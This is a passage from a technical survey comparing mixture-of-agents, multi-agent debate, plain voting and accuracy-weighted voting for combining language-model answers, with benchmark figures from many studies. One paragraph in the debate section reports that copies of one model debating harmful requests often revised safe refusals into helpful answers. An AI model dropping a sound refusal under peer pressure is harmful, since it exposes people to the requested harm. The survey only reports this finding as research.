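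Knowing the type of question helped much more than mixing models. With the right specialist for each benchmark and the same aggregator, Self-MoA averaged 62.73%. Mixing achieved only about a ninth of that gain, and identifying the two mixtures that worked required the answer key.

Mixing gets a fairer test when the two models are about equally accurate. On MMLU, Llama 3.1 8B scored 66.40% alone and Qwen2-7B scored 66.16%. Combining three proposals from each gave 70.73%, which beat combining six from Qwen (69.01%) but not six from Llama (71.27%). Llama's samples were more useful to combine than Qwen's, despite the models' similar accuracy on single answers.

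However, Qwen was the aggregator in all three cases, so in the winning system Llama proposed answers and Qwen wrote the final one. The main AlpacaEval result also used two models, with WizardLM as the proposer and Qwen1.5-110B as the aggregator. These experiments show that it is better to take all the proposals from one model, but not that a second model adds nothing.

Another experiment suggests that mixing can help. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so Li and colleagues built a version of Self-MoA that combines samples in small groups, carrying the latest combined answer into the next group. After it had combined 30 samples from Qwen2-7B on MMLU, adding answers from Llama, which was about as accurate as Qwen, raised accuracy by around 2 points, while adding answers from DeepSeek-Coder instead, which was about 5 points weaker, lowered it by more than 1.5.

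Diminishing returns from repeated sampling may explain the apparent conflict with the six-proposal result, where mixing lost to six samples from Llama. The first few samples from a good model would still differ usefully, but by the thirtieth, another sample would add little, and a second model of equal quality would add more.

### Newer models and harder questions

Li and colleagues' models are old and small by today's standards. In *Mo' Models, Mo' Problems*, Marjanović, Xu and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on three difficult science tests with 23 open models from 2024 to 2026, the largest with 1.6 trillion parameters. They took five answers from each model and tried several ways of choosing pools of 3 to 20 models, including by size, by accuracy, by how much the models' right answers or errors differed, and by asking GPT-5 to pick.

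On Humanity's Last Exam, the best score from a single model rose from 29.4% with one answer to 32.2% with a vote over five answers, and to 36.5% when another model picked one of the five. The model that picked, gpt-oss-120b, was one of the strongest in the study, so part of the gain over voting may come from its own knowledge.

Adding different models, by contrast, nearly always lowered a pool's result relative to its best member. Most mixed pools ended up below that member, even though their oracle accuracy kept rising. On Humanity's Last Exam, the only pools that beat their best member contained models from a single family, such as Google's Gemma 4. On the other two tests, a judge working with pools chosen partly or wholly for accuracy gained about 2 points on one and less than 1 point on the other.

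The voting method may have put mixed pools at a disadvantage. Most of the questions had free-text answers, so a program grouped answers with similar wording before counting them. Different models may phrase the same answer differently, which would split their votes.

Ali avoided that problem on two multiple-choice science tests and kept repeated sampling as the baseline throughout. Ten open models answered each question 24 times. For each of the 45 possible pairs, Ali started with the better model's 24-sample vote and added the other model's votes so that these made up 40% of the total. This raised accuracy for 20 pairs on SuperGPQA and 11 on GPQA Diamond. On a third test, in which the models investigated computer evidence, only 7 pairs gained, and accuracy fell by 3.5 points on average. On all three tests, pairs whose models differed more in accuracy tended to gain less.

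Adding votes from a second model of almost the same quality can improve on repeated sampling of the best model, but it does not do so reliably. The two most accurate models were Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.6 27B. On SuperGPQA, Gemma scored 66.1% with one answer and 69.0% with a vote over 24 answers, and adding Qwen's votes at equal weight raised accuracy to 70.8%. On GPQA Diamond, where Gemma scored 88.1% and Qwen 86.1% by voting over their own answers, adding Qwen's votes to Gemma's lowered accuracy at every weight Ali tried.

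### Choosing one answer instead of blending them

*When Agents Disagree* (Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev, 2026) argues that the case against mixing depends on the aggregation rule. Wang and colleagues and Li and colleagues both had an aggregator blend the proposals. Blending can spoil an outstanding answer by combining it with worse ones, while a judge that picks a single answer can keep the outstanding one.

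Their model describes a rule by its selection quality, s, which is 0 for a random choice among the answers and 1 for a perfect one. If M is the average quality of the pool's answers and O is the quality a perfect choice would reach, the expected result is

s × O + (1 − s) × M.

Setting this equal to B, the quality of the best model, gives s = (B − M) / (O − M). The mixed pool beats its best member only when s is above this value. For the 90%, 60% and 60% models, M is 70% and O is 98.4%, so s must exceed 20 / 28.4, or about 0.70. The majority vote scores 79.2%, which is an s of only 0.32. This pool could beat its best member, but only with a much better rule than a plain vote.

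One test compared each system's answers on 42 tasks with those of a single Claude Opus model. A mixed team whose answers went to a judge won 81.0% of the time, while a team of identical Opus models won 51.2%. The mixed team won 49.6% of the time with a majority vote and 17.9% when a model blended the answers.

The size of this effect is doubtful. The judges' preferences influenced both the choice of answers and the scoring. When separate judges did the scoring, the win rates were 53% to 67% lower, though the direction of every finding held. The theory also assumes that a judge gains nothing from choosing among samples of one model, but Marjanović and colleagues found that on Humanity's Last Exam, the judge's choice among five samples scored 4.3 points higher than a vote.

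Li and colleagues also tested the aggregator without blending, by asking it to pick the most consistent of the proposed responses on AlpacaEval. WizardLM's samples still beat the six-model mix, 60.2% to 53.8%, so blending alone does not explain Self-MoA's lead. The most consistent response is not always the best one, though, and a good judge of quality might have reversed the order.

### Votes at matched accuracy

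Chen tested this with plain votes among newer models, first without controlling for their quality and then with that control. The first test used all 455 three-model teams from a pool of 15, which included Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On MMLU-Pro, the vote scored on average 10 points below the team's best member. On a mix of easier tests, where the models' scores were closer, the average loss was 2 points. Teams with less correlated errors seemed to do somewhat better on MMLU-Pro, but the trend was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

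For the controlled test, Chen selected six models with accuracies between 74% and 86.5% on MMLU-Pro, and compared three answers from different models with three samples from the best one. Errors had a correlation of 0.80 among the repeated samples and 0.42 among the different models. The mixed pool scored 2.7 points higher on average. Chen repeated the comparison with 60 random divisions of the collected samples, and the mixed pool scored higher every time, by 1 to 5 points.

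Those 60 repeats used the same models and questions, so they rule out luck in sampling but not in the choice of models or test. On 200 questions, 2.7 points is five or six more correct answers. Chen also reports that another way of combining the answers gave a smaller gain that was not statistically significant. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems where the different models' errors were more correlated (0.59), the advantage was 2.0 points, which was also not significant.

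Combining models of nearly equal accuracy limits the possible loss more reliably than it produces a gain. In *BioEVAL*, a vote of the three most accurate models scored 90.0%, the same as the best model alone, and a vote of the top five scored 91.1%.

Li and colleagues' study and Chen's used different models, tests and aggregation rules, but both suggest that a mixed pool can beat repeated samples from its best member when its models are about equally accurate on the task and tend to miss different questions. Equal accuracy is not sufficient, as the results for Llama and Qwen on MMLU show, and neither study establishes how large a gap is too large. A 5-point gap was enough to cause a loss in Li and colleagues' sequential test, while Chen's mixed pool won with members up to 12.5 points apart. Anyone building a pool has to use labelled questions from the task to check how accurate the models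 are and how much their errors overlap. If the pool proves unsuitable, they can use the same results to choose which model to sample repeatedly.

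## The case for debate and the case for a plain vote

A plain vote counts the agents' initial answers, while a debate lets them read one another's reasoning and revise their answers before the count. Supporters of debate argue that the reasoning contains evidence that a plain vote leaves out. Supporters of voting reply that debate spreads wrong answers about as readily as right ones and uses many more tokens.

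### How a debate runs

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, use a typical procedure:

1. Each agent receives the question and writes an answer with its reasoning, without seeing the others.
2. Each agent then receives the question again, along with its own response and those of its peers. The prompt asks it to treat the other opinions as advice and give a revised answer.
3. Step 2 repeats for a fixed number of rounds. Some versions stop early if all the agents agree.
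4. A program counts the last answers and returns the most common one.

Debate designs differ in which responses each agent reads. In an all-to-all debate, every agent reads every other agent's response. In a sparse debate, each agent reads only some of the other responses, for instance those of its two neighbours in a ring, which saves tokens. In a centralised debate, one agent reads all the responses and writes an updated one in each round. Agents usually revise at the same time, but in some designs they take turns. Some designs add an agent that summarises the discussion, and others replace the final vote with a judge.

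This kind of debate ends in a vote, so a plain vote is the same procedure without the rounds of revision. Anyone who runs a debate already has the first answers and can count them without running the models again. The rounds of revision are worth running only if they improve on that count.

### What an argument adds to an answer

Suppose four agents work on a mathematics problem. Three make different mistakes and one gets it right, so their four different answers tie in a vote. In a debate, the other three receive the correct working and can check it line by line, which is often easier than finding the solution. The correct agent could then persuade the others. A vote also ignores the agents' reasoning, so a correct agent always loses when a majority agrees on a wrong answer, even if its reasons are good.

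Yang, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multi-Agent Debate as Test-Time Scaling*, found some evidence of this. They ran debates among four copies of Qwen2.5-3B on MATH-500 and looked at the questions that exactly one copy had first answered correctly. After four rounds, accuracy on those questions was 64%. In a vote on the first answers, the correct answer could at best have tied, and only if the three wrong answers were all different.

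Debate did recover right answers from the minority, but the extra attempts may explain part of that recovery, since each agent wrote up to three more solutions after its first. On the whole test, a vote over 16 separate samples, the same maximum number of solutions, did at least as well as the debate, scoring 72.1% against 71.3%.

### Belief as a running count

Choi and colleagues explain results like this with a model that leaves out the reasoning. An agent's belief is a list of positive numbers, one for each possible answer, which work like votes already counted. An agent with 6 for the right answer and 4 for a wrong one gives the right answer a probability of 6/10, or 60%. An agent with 60 and 40 gives it the same probability but holds the belief more firmly, because a few new votes would barely change that probability. The numbers define a Dirichlet distribution.

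In each round, every agent draws an answer at random according to its belief. It then adds 1 to the matching number for each answer it can see, including its own.

Suppose five agents all start with 6 and 4 and all see one another's answers. On average, three of the five answers are right, so the new numbers are 9 and 6, and the belief in the right answer is 9/15, which is still 60%. In a single debate, the belief can rise as high as 11/15, or 73%, if all five answers are right, or fall as low as 6/15, or 40%, if all five are wrong. Averaged over every possible outcome, it stays at 60%, and the same holds for every later round. The belief is therefore a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value always equals its current value.

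A vote does better than 60% immediately. If five independent agents are each right 60% of the time, the chance that at least three are right is

0.6⁵ + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² = 68.3%.

The theorem concerns a single agent's belief, but a debate also ends in a vote, so the fair comparison is between a vote before the exchange and one after it. In this example, the vote after one round is right 67.5% of the time, slightly less than before. The exchange has given all five agents the same belief, so when chance shifts that belief toward the wrong answer, all five become more likely to vote wrong. The loss is larger when the agents hold their initial beliefs less firmly. If they start with 0.6 and 0.4 instead of 6 and 4, the vote after one round is right only 64.6% of the time.

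### What the experiments found

Choi and colleagues tested five copies of one model on seven benchmarks: arithmetic, school word problems, medicine, formal logic, two tests of common sense and one of predicting which of two responses people preferred. They ran each debate for two, three and five rounds. The table gives average accuracy, using the best of the three lengths for each kind of debate.

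| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 72.0% | 62.0% |
| All-to-all debate | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Sparse debate | 73.3% | 69.9% |
| Centralised debate | 66.7% | 60.9% |
| Plain vote | 76.9% | 72.4% |

Voting beat debate with both models, and longer debates usually did worse. With Qwen, the average for all-to-all debate fell from 73.8% after two rounds to 70.5% after five.

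Two tests account for Qwen's result. On arithmetic, the vote scored 99% and the two-round all-to-all debate scored 76%. On word problems, they scored 94% and 89%. On the other five tests, that debate was about a point ahead on average. With Llama, the vote led on those five by 1.4 points. Voting was therefore much better for calculation and roughly tied with debate elsewhere.

The drop in arithmetic accuracy is also too large for the theorem to explain. Single Qwen answers were right 81% of the time, but the agents' average accuracy was 54% after the first round of debate. On word problems, it fell from 87% to 77%. A martingale has no tendency to fall, so revision itself must have lowered accuracy on these two tests. On the other five tests, the first round changed Qwen's average accuracy by less than 2 points, much as the theorem predicts, although accuracy on formal logic then fell from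 49% to 40% by the fifth round.

Larger models narrowed the gap. With Qwen2.5-32B, the vote scored 94.3% on word problems and the best debate 94.0%. With three GPT-4 agents, the two methods were within a point of each other on all four tests.

Grading may explain why some earlier studies favoured debate. Choi and colleagues regraded the word problems with an earlier debate study's grading program, which often failed to find the final answer in a response. With that program, debate beat the vote by 75% to 67%. When they told the agents to put the final answer in a fixed format, the vote won by 94% to 89%.

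They also tried to steer debates towards the right answer. In one version, an agent kept its answer if it matched the previous round's majority, and in another, it adopted the majority answer 30% of the time. Both raised Qwen's two-round all-to-all debate to about 76%, still just short of the plain vote. A third version used the answer key to freeze any agent that reached the right answer, and the average rose above 80%. That version is impossible in practice, and some of its gain comes from giving wrong agents repeated chances to reach the right answer. Still, it shows that agents in ordinary debates often reached the right answer and then abandoned it.

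### What the theorem leaves out

In Choi and colleagues' model, an answer counts the same whether it comes from a careful proof or a lucky guess. The theorem therefore describes a debate in which the arguments make no difference, and only experiments can show how closely real debates match this description.

*Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) adds a "private critique", which an agent forms from the others' arguments and adds to its counts. For the agent that starts with counts of 6 and 4, the expected counts after five answers are 9 and 6. If its critique then adds 4 to the right answer and 1 to the wrong one, the counts become 13 and 7, and its belief in the right answer rises from 60% to 65%. A critique that split its weight 60 to 40 would leave the belief at 60%. Debate improves on the starting belief when agents are better at telling sound arguments from unsound ones than they were at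 answering the question. The paper proposes training models in debate to develop that ability.

The theorem also assumes that each agent is exactly as accurate as the average of the agents it listens to, itself included. Identical copies in an all-to-all debate meet this condition, but models from different families usually do not. In an appendix, Choi and colleagues extend the result to unequal agents. If all the agents see one another and hold their beliefs equally firmly, each agent's belief can drift, but the group's average belief is still a martingale.

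For example, suppose one agent has a belief of 90% in the right answer and two have 60%, each with counts that add up to 10. Of the three answers they all see, 2.1 are right on average. The strong agent's expected belief falls to (9 + 2.1)/13, or 85%, and the weaker agents' rises to (6 + 2.1)/13, or 62%. The average stays at 70% because the weaker agents together gain exactly what the strong one loses. Anyone who could have used the strong agent alone is therefore worse off. Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern in mathematics debates between model families, where accuracy usually settled between that of the strongest and weakest members.

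The result changes if the strong agent holds its belief more firmly. With counts of 90 and 10, it falls only to 89.4%, the weaker agents still rise to 62%, and the average rises to 71.3%. Debate can therefore help a mixed pool if agents are harder to persuade when they are right than when they are wrong.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, try to bring this about by having each agent state its confidence on a scale from 0 to 10. They train the model with rewards for right answers and for confidence that matches its accuracy, so that it learns to report its confidence accurately and to give more weight to confident peers. They also start the debate from a deliberately varied set of first answers, which is more likely to include a right one. Their methods beat ordinary debate and a majority vote on six question-answering tests.

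Both changes complicate a comparison with voting. The training rewards right answers directly, so the voters need the same training for a fair test. Selecting varied answers requires extra samples and discards information a vote uses, namely how common each answer was. The proof that variety helps also assumes that a debate is at least as likely to succeed when it starts with more distinct answers.

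Choi and colleagues tested different agents, but the agents were all copies of Qwen2.5-7B given personas such as doctor, mathematician and programmer. On medicine, debate scored 84.2% and the vote 82.4%, a difference of five questions out of 272. On word problems, the vote scored 93.7% and debate 89.0%. Personas add no knowledge, so these results, including the small gain on medicine, are weak evidence about a pool of models with different training.

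### When revision helps and when it hurts

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, gives a simple rule for the effect of one round. Let p be the agents' accuracy before the round, a the chance that a wrong agent becomes right, and b the chance that a right agent becomes wrong. Accuracy then changes by

(1 − p) × a − p × b,

which is positive only when p is below a / (a + b). If wrong agents correct themselves 30% of the time and right agents go wrong 10% of the time, the threshold is 75%. Agents that start at 60% rise to 66%, while agents that start at 90% fall to 84%, because they have many more right answers to lose.

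The rule treats a and b as fixed, although a stronger model might lose fewer right answers. It suggests that debate should do best with weak models and hard questions. Yang and colleagues tested this by giving each method at most 16 responses per problem. The vote used 16 separate samples. The debates used two agents for eight rounds, four agents for four rounds, or eight agents for two rounds. The easier test was MATH-500, and the harder one combined two years of problems from AIME, an American competition for strong school students.

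| Model | MATH-500: vote | MATH-500: best debate | AIME: vote | AIME: best debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.5% | 59.1% | 2.2% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 72.1% | 72.0% | 8.9% | 11.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.3% | 80.2% | 15.6% | 16.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 83.1% | 82.3% | 20.6% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.4% | 78.8% | 16.7% | 13.3% |
| GPT-4o | 79.8% | 79.2% | 16.7% | 13.3% |

These results fit the prediction, since debate led only for the three smallest models on AIME and, very slightly, for GPT-4o-mini on MATH-500. Yang and colleagues suggest that on very hard problems the sampled answers are too scattered for a vote to produce a clear winner, but agents that read the solutions can still recognise a good one.

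The evidence is thin, however. Two years of AIME contain 60 problems, so a lead of 2.2 points amounts to little more than one problem. The table also uses the best of three debate layouts, which favours debate. On MATH-500, the best layout for every model in the table was eight agents with two rounds, the one closest to a plain vote. The comparison matches the number of responses but doesn't count the tokens agents use to read one another's responses.

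Debate was more clearly useful when replies could not be counted as votes. Yang and colleagues also gave models harmful requests, to which a safe reply might be a refusal or a careful explanation. Debates among copies of one model often made the replies less safe, because the agents revised early refusals into helpful answers. Debates among models from different families usually made the replies about as safe as those of the safest member, and a pool of Qwen and Llama became safer than either. When the safest model's first reply was unsafe, it often adopted a safe one from another model.

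### How a group settles on a shared mistake

Estornell and Liu (2024), in *Multi-LLM Debate*, had already warned that debate can turn into an echo chamber. In their theory, a model reads the question and the other responses, infers an underlying idea that would explain them, and answers according to that idea. For each response it reads, the model multiplies an idea's weight by the probability that the idea would produce that response.

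Repetition therefore has a large effect. If a response is twice as likely to come from a wrong idea as from the right one, seeing it once doubles the odds of the wrong idea, and seeing it six times multiplies them by 64. This is reasonable if the six responses come from independent sources. But six copies of one model may all be repeating the same error, in which case five of the responses add almost no information.

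Estornell and Liu prove three results from this theory:

- As the number of identical agents grows, the chance that another round changes the group's leading idea falls towards zero.
- If enough responses share an idea, that idea determines the next answer, and both the question and the dissenting responses lose their influence.
- The more agents share a misconception, the lower the expected accuracy at the end of the debate.

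They add that models from different developers may not solve the problem, because overlapping training data can give them the same misconceptions.

To test the effect of repetition, they showed a model eleven responses and varied how many gave one randomly chosen answer. GPT-3.5, Mistral and two generations of Llama became more likely to give that answer as more of the responses contained it. They then changed the debate by removing near-duplicate responses, keeping those most relevant to the question, and having a model find and correct misconceptions in them. With six copies of GPT-3.5 on MMLU, accuracy was 73% for a single answer, 74% for ordinary debate and 79% for the modified debate. The main comparison does not include a plain vote on the first answers, so it is unclear whether the modified debate was better than one.

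In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiment, five copies of Llama 3.1 8B debated 250 MMLU-Pro questions for three rounds. After the debate, they were unanimous and wrong on 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers, so debate made agreement a much worse sign that an answer was right. Accuracy was similar, at 56.7% for debate and 58.1% for a vote over a larger set of samples that used fewer tokens.

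### Debates that preserve disagreement

The most developed recent defence of debate blames these failures on the instructions. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, compare three sets of instructions for two agents from different families:

- Competitive debate assigns the agents opposite sides and asks each to convince a judge. An agent can succeed with a misleading argument, so in the worst case the judge learns nothing from the debate.
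- Consensus debate asks the agents to agree. A strong agent may then drop a correct objection, and the judge never sees it.
- Collaborative debate asks the agents to supply missing evidence, accept each other's correct points and look for weaknesses in their own claims. A program checks that their quotations match the source text exactly.

The main task was to decide whether a response written by GPT-4 contained a mistake. If a judge could always pick the right model when two disagreed, pairs of models would make between 18% and 77% fewer errors than their better member, so debate had plenty of room to improve accuracy.

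The results are F2 scores out of 100, which combine the share of mistakes found with the share of alarms that are correct, giving more weight to finding mistakes. Over ten runs, GPT-4o-mini alone averaged 81.0 and Llama 3.1 70B averaged 77.3. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the pair scored 83.5 in collaborative debate, 82.1 in consensus debate and 62.1 in competitive debate. In a separate comparison, the score from voting levelled off at about 82 as the number of samples from the two models grew, while collaborative debate scored higher with fewer model calls.

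This is better evidence for debate than most, because the agents came from different families and the vote had a comparable budget. But the choice of score matters. If 60% of responses contain a mistake, a system that flagged every response would score 88 on F2. On F1, which weights precision and recall equally, the same pair scored 76.3 in collaborative debate and 74.3 with a simple vote, while GPT-4o-mini alone scored 74.9. Debate's advantage on F1 was therefore only 1 to 2 points.

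The quality of the partner also mattered, and better instructions reduced the damage from a weak one but did not remove it. When GPT-4o-mini debated the much weaker Mistral Small, even the collaborative version scored 79.4, below the 81.0 that GPT-4o-mini scored alone.

### When each agent has different evidence

Copies of one model that receive the same prompt have the same training and the same text to work from. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that exchanging messages cannot improve their answers if they are ideal reasoners, because the messages contain no evidence that the recipient lacks. Real models are not ideal reasoners, so debate might still help by making them work longer on the problem, but drawing more samples might help too. Debate is more likely to help when each agent has evidence that the others lack.

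Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this on 200 problems in which five copies of Llama 3.1 8B had to choose among four candidates. Every agent saw four facts that favoured the wrong candidate, but only two of the six that favoured the right one. The agents chose correctly 18.2% of the time after debating, compared with an estimated 10.9% for a vote without communication. The difference was 7.3 points (95% interval 2.4 to 12.2). A single copy given all the facts was right 92.5% of the time and used about a thirtieth of the tokens.

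Even the debate's 7.3-point lead may have little to do with shared evidence. Choosing among four candidates at random would have scored 25%, more than the debate. In a control condition, agents that received messages from unrelated problems scored 24.8%. Most agents began with the wrong candidate, so anything that made them switch was likely to help. When an agent and its four peers all named the same wrong candidate, the agent switched 4.4% of the time after reading real messages and 63% of the time after reading irrelevant ones. A stricter estimate of what the vote could achieve also cuts the debate's lead to 3.5 points, which could be due to chance.

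All five agents mentioned both of their private facts in their messages in only 6% of the problems. Complete disclosure is rare even when each agent shares most of its facts. If each agent mentioned each of its two facts 62% of the time, independently, all ten mentions would occur less than 1% of the time. Some facts went to more than one agent, so the group could sometimes assemble all six facts without all ten mentions.

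Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, show why agents leave such facts out. One of their problems asks four agents where to evacuate a town. All four learn that one destination, West City, has hotels and supplies and lies across a bridge, that another, East Town, has shelter and lies through a tunnel, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to a third, North Hill. Each agent also receives one private fact:

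- the river is just below the bridge;
- a dam upstream is about to release water;
- a supply truck was heading for the tunnel;
- a large fire is blocking the supply truck.

Together, these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, which leaves the driveway to North Hill. But an agent told only that a truck was heading for the tunnel has little reason to mention it, because the fact seems unimportant on its own. The agents also aren't told that their information differs, so they have no reason to ask what facts the others have. The facts they share all point away from North Hill, so they tend to agree from the start and find little to discuss.

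On three such problems, GPT-4.1 agents were right 0.8% of the time before discussion and 23.3% afterwards, compared with 73.3% when every agent had all the facts. People also struggled, improving from 12.5% to 38.5%, compared with 60.4% when they had all the facts. Across 65 problems and 15 models, groups with divided information averaged 30.1%, while single agents with complete information averaged 80.7%. A vote on the first answers would have done very badly here, because hardly any agent starts with the right answer. Discussion can therefore help in a way that voting cannot, although some of the improvement may again come from disrupting a wrong consensus.

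Li, Naito and Shirado found that the models could use the private facts once they had been stated. Larger models and models that reasoned better alone were not reliably better in groups, and larger groups did worse. A short, structured procedure for exchanging information raised accuracy substantially across model families. Such a procedure is easier to follow when the private facts are in the prompt, because an agent can list them. When a mixed pool answers an ordinary question, the models differ in what they learned in training, and no agent has a list of what the others missed.

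## The case for weighting votes by accuracy and overlap

A plain vote gives a model that is right 90% of the time the same influence as one that is right 60% of the time. Supporters of weighted voting accept counting answers but object to counting them equally. A weighted vote can use results on earlier questions to account for how accurate each model is and how often two models give the same answer.

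### The best weights for independent models

Suppose several models with independent errors answer a yes-or-no question, and both answers are equally likely beforehand. Let p be a model's accuracy. If "yes" is correct, the probability of the observed votes is the product of p for every model that voted "yes" and 1 − p for every model that voted "no". If "no" is correct, p and 1 − p change places. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the odds that "yes" is correct:

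(product of p / (1 − p) over the "yes" voters) ÷ (product of p / (1 − p) over the "no" voters)

Taking logarithms turns the products into sums. Each model's vote therefore gets the weight

w = log(p / (1 − p))

and the answer with the larger total wins. A model at 50% gets a weight of zero, and a model below 50% gets a negative one, because its vote is evidence for the other answer. Nitzan and Paroush published this result in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982). As Berend and Kontorovich (2013) point out in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, it holds when errors are independent and the true accuracies are known.

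For the pool with accuracies of 90%, 60% and 60%, the weights are 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41. The two weaker models' weights total 0.81, so they cannot outvote the strong one. The weighted vote scores 90%, well above the plain vote's 79.2% but no better than the best model alone. With three models that all beat chance, the best weights always produce either a plain vote or the best model's own answer.

A fourth model allows something in between. With accuracies of 90%, 80%, 70% and 60%, the weights are 2.20, 1.39, 0.85 and 0.41. The three weaker models total 2.64, so they outvote the best one only when they all agree against it. They are all right and the best model is wrong on 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 3.4% of questions, and the reverse happens on 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 2.2%. The weighted vote scores 91.2%, compared with 90% for the best member and 85% for a plain vote that breaks ties at random.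 A plain vote that broke ties in favour of the best member would make the same decisions as the weighted vote, so in this pool weighting helps only by settling ties.

With K options, the weight becomes

w = log((K − 1) × p / (1 − p))

if each model's errors fall evenly on the K − 1 wrong options. Two models that make independent mistakes are then unlikely to make the same one, so their agreement is stronger evidence. With ten options, the 90% model has a weight of 4.39 and each 60% model has 2.60. The weaker pair can now outvote the strong model, and the pool scores 92%.

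That gain disappears if the weaker models choose the same wrong option whenever both are wrong. The same weights then score 79.2%, the same as a plain vote with two options. Real models can come close to this: *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* reports an 87% overlap in wrong choices.

The formula is also sensitive to errors in measuring accuracy. A model with a true accuracy of 90% has a 12% chance of answering 20 out of 20 labelled questions correctly, and the formula would then give it infinite weight. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) considers log-odds weights mathematically appealing but problematic in practice, and uses weights with upper and lower limits instead.

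### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, faced a similar problem with medical records, where observers disagreed about a patient and nobody knew the true answer. Their method gives each observer a table showing how often that observer reports each answer when a given answer is true. It starts with a rough guess at the true answers, such as the majority vote, and then alternates between two steps:

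1. Estimate each observer's table by comparing that observer's reports with the current guess.
2. Use all the tables to recalculate the probability of each possible true answer.

The steps repeat until the estimates stabilize. *AGORA* (2026), a study of combining language models' ratings, notes that each model's table has K(K − 1) free numbers when there are K options, so four options require 12 numbers per model.

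A two-option example shows why agreement can reveal accuracy. For two models with independent errors, the agreement rate minus the disagreement rate equals (2p₁ − 1) × (2p₂ − 1). In the 90%, 60% and 60% pool, the strong model agrees with each weaker one on 58% of questions, a difference of 0.16. The weaker models agree with each other on 52%, a difference of 0.04. For the strong model,

(2p − 1)² = 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64

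so 2p − 1 = 0.8 and p = 90%. The calculation needs at least three models. It also needs the assumption that they generally beat chance, because accuracies of 10%, 40% and 40% would produce exactly the same agreement.

Shared errors can reverse the result. Suppose the two weaker models share much of their training and agree on 90% of questions, while their accuracies and their agreement with the strong model stay the same. The same calculation now estimates the weaker models' accuracy at 95% and the strong model's at 59%. A vote weighted by these estimates would score 64%, even though the strong model alone scores 90%.

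Such overlap is common. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimated that the votes of ten open-weight models judging pairs of responses carried only as much evidence as the votes of 3.51 independent judges.

### Optimal Weight

Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, apply these ideas to language models. Their first method, Optimal Weight, works as follows:

1. Shuffle the answer options of every question at random.
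2. Collect one answer from each model.
3. For each option, add up the weights log((K − 1) × p / (1 − p)) of the models that chose it.
4. Return the option with the largest total.

It has been proved that no other rule with the same information has higher expected accuracy. The proof assumes that the order of the options does not affect a model's choice, and that the models' answers are independent once the right answer is fixed. Shuffling the options spreads a model's errors evenly over the wrong letters, but it doesn't make the models independent. Two models with the same false belief will choose the same wrong option wherever the shuffle puts it.

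The theorem implies that a plain vote is the best rule when all the models are equally accurate. It also implies that when their accuracies differ, Optimal Weight beats every member unless the best one's weight is at least as large as all the other weights combined, as it is in the 90%, 60% and 60% pool.

Ai and colleagues also extend the proof to questions of varying difficulty, where hard questions lower every model's accuracy at once. In this version, a wrong option is never more likely than the right one on any question, so the proof covers shared difficulty but not shared misconceptions, where most models prefer the same wrong answer.

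Optimal Weight needs every model's accuracy in advance. When there are no labelled questions, Ai and colleagues estimate the accuracies in one of two ways. OW-L finds the accuracies that best fit how often each pair of models agrees, using the calculation above adapted to K options. OW-I creates a provisional answer key with their other method, Inverse Surprising Popularity, and counts how often each model matches it.

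### From surprising popularity to its inverse

Inverse Surprising Popularity adapts a rule designed for human crowds. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most answered "yes", probably because Philadelphia is large and historic. The minority who answered "no" probably knew that the capital is Harrisburg. Weighting the votes by confidence did not help, because both groups were about equally confident.

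Their solution was to also ask people to predict how others would vote, and to choose the answer that was more popular than predicted. Suppose 90% of people would vote "yes" if Philadelphia were the capital and 60% would if it were not. People who are unsure predict something in between, such as 75%. Because Philadelphia is not the capital, only 60% vote "yes". The correct answer, "no", is therefore surprisingly popular, with 40% of the votes instead of the predicted 25%.

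Across 490 questions about subjects such as state capitals, skin lesions and art prices, this rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote, and 48% fewer on state capitals alone. It works on a single question with no record of past accuracy, but each voter also has to predict how the others will vote.

Ai and colleagues replace these predictions with statistics. Over many questions, they count how often model i chooses option s when model j chooses option a, written P(i chooses s | j chooses a). A direct copy of Prelec and colleagues' rule would use the answer that j actually gave. Ai and colleagues found that this version does worse than a plain vote, so they reversed it by using the answers that j did not give:

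1. For each pair of models i and j, average P(i chooses s | j chooses a) over every option a that j did not choose.
2. Average the result over all the other models j, which gives model i's expected vote for s.
3. Add up the expected votes of all the models.
4. Subtract this sum from the actual number of votes for s. The difference is the option's advantage.
5. Return the option with the largest advantage.

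With two options, shuffled answers and no preference for either position, the formula simplifies to weighting each model's vote in proportion to how often it agrees with the others on average. The direct copy of the human rule instead weights each vote in proportion to how often the model disagrees. If most models are right most of the time, frequent agreement is a sign of accuracy, which explains why reversing the rule helps.

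A correct minority can still win. In one of Ai and colleagues' examples, four models are always right and five pick between two options at random. A plain vote fails when all five pick wrong, which happens once in 32 questions, while Inverse Surprising Popularity is always right. The four reliable models agree with the rest of the pool 69% of the time on average, compared with 50% for the other five, so their votes get enough weight to win. But these four are more reliable on every kind of question. A model that was right about one fact that the others got wrong, like the people who knew about Harrisburg, would get no extra weight for it.

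### What the theorem guarantees

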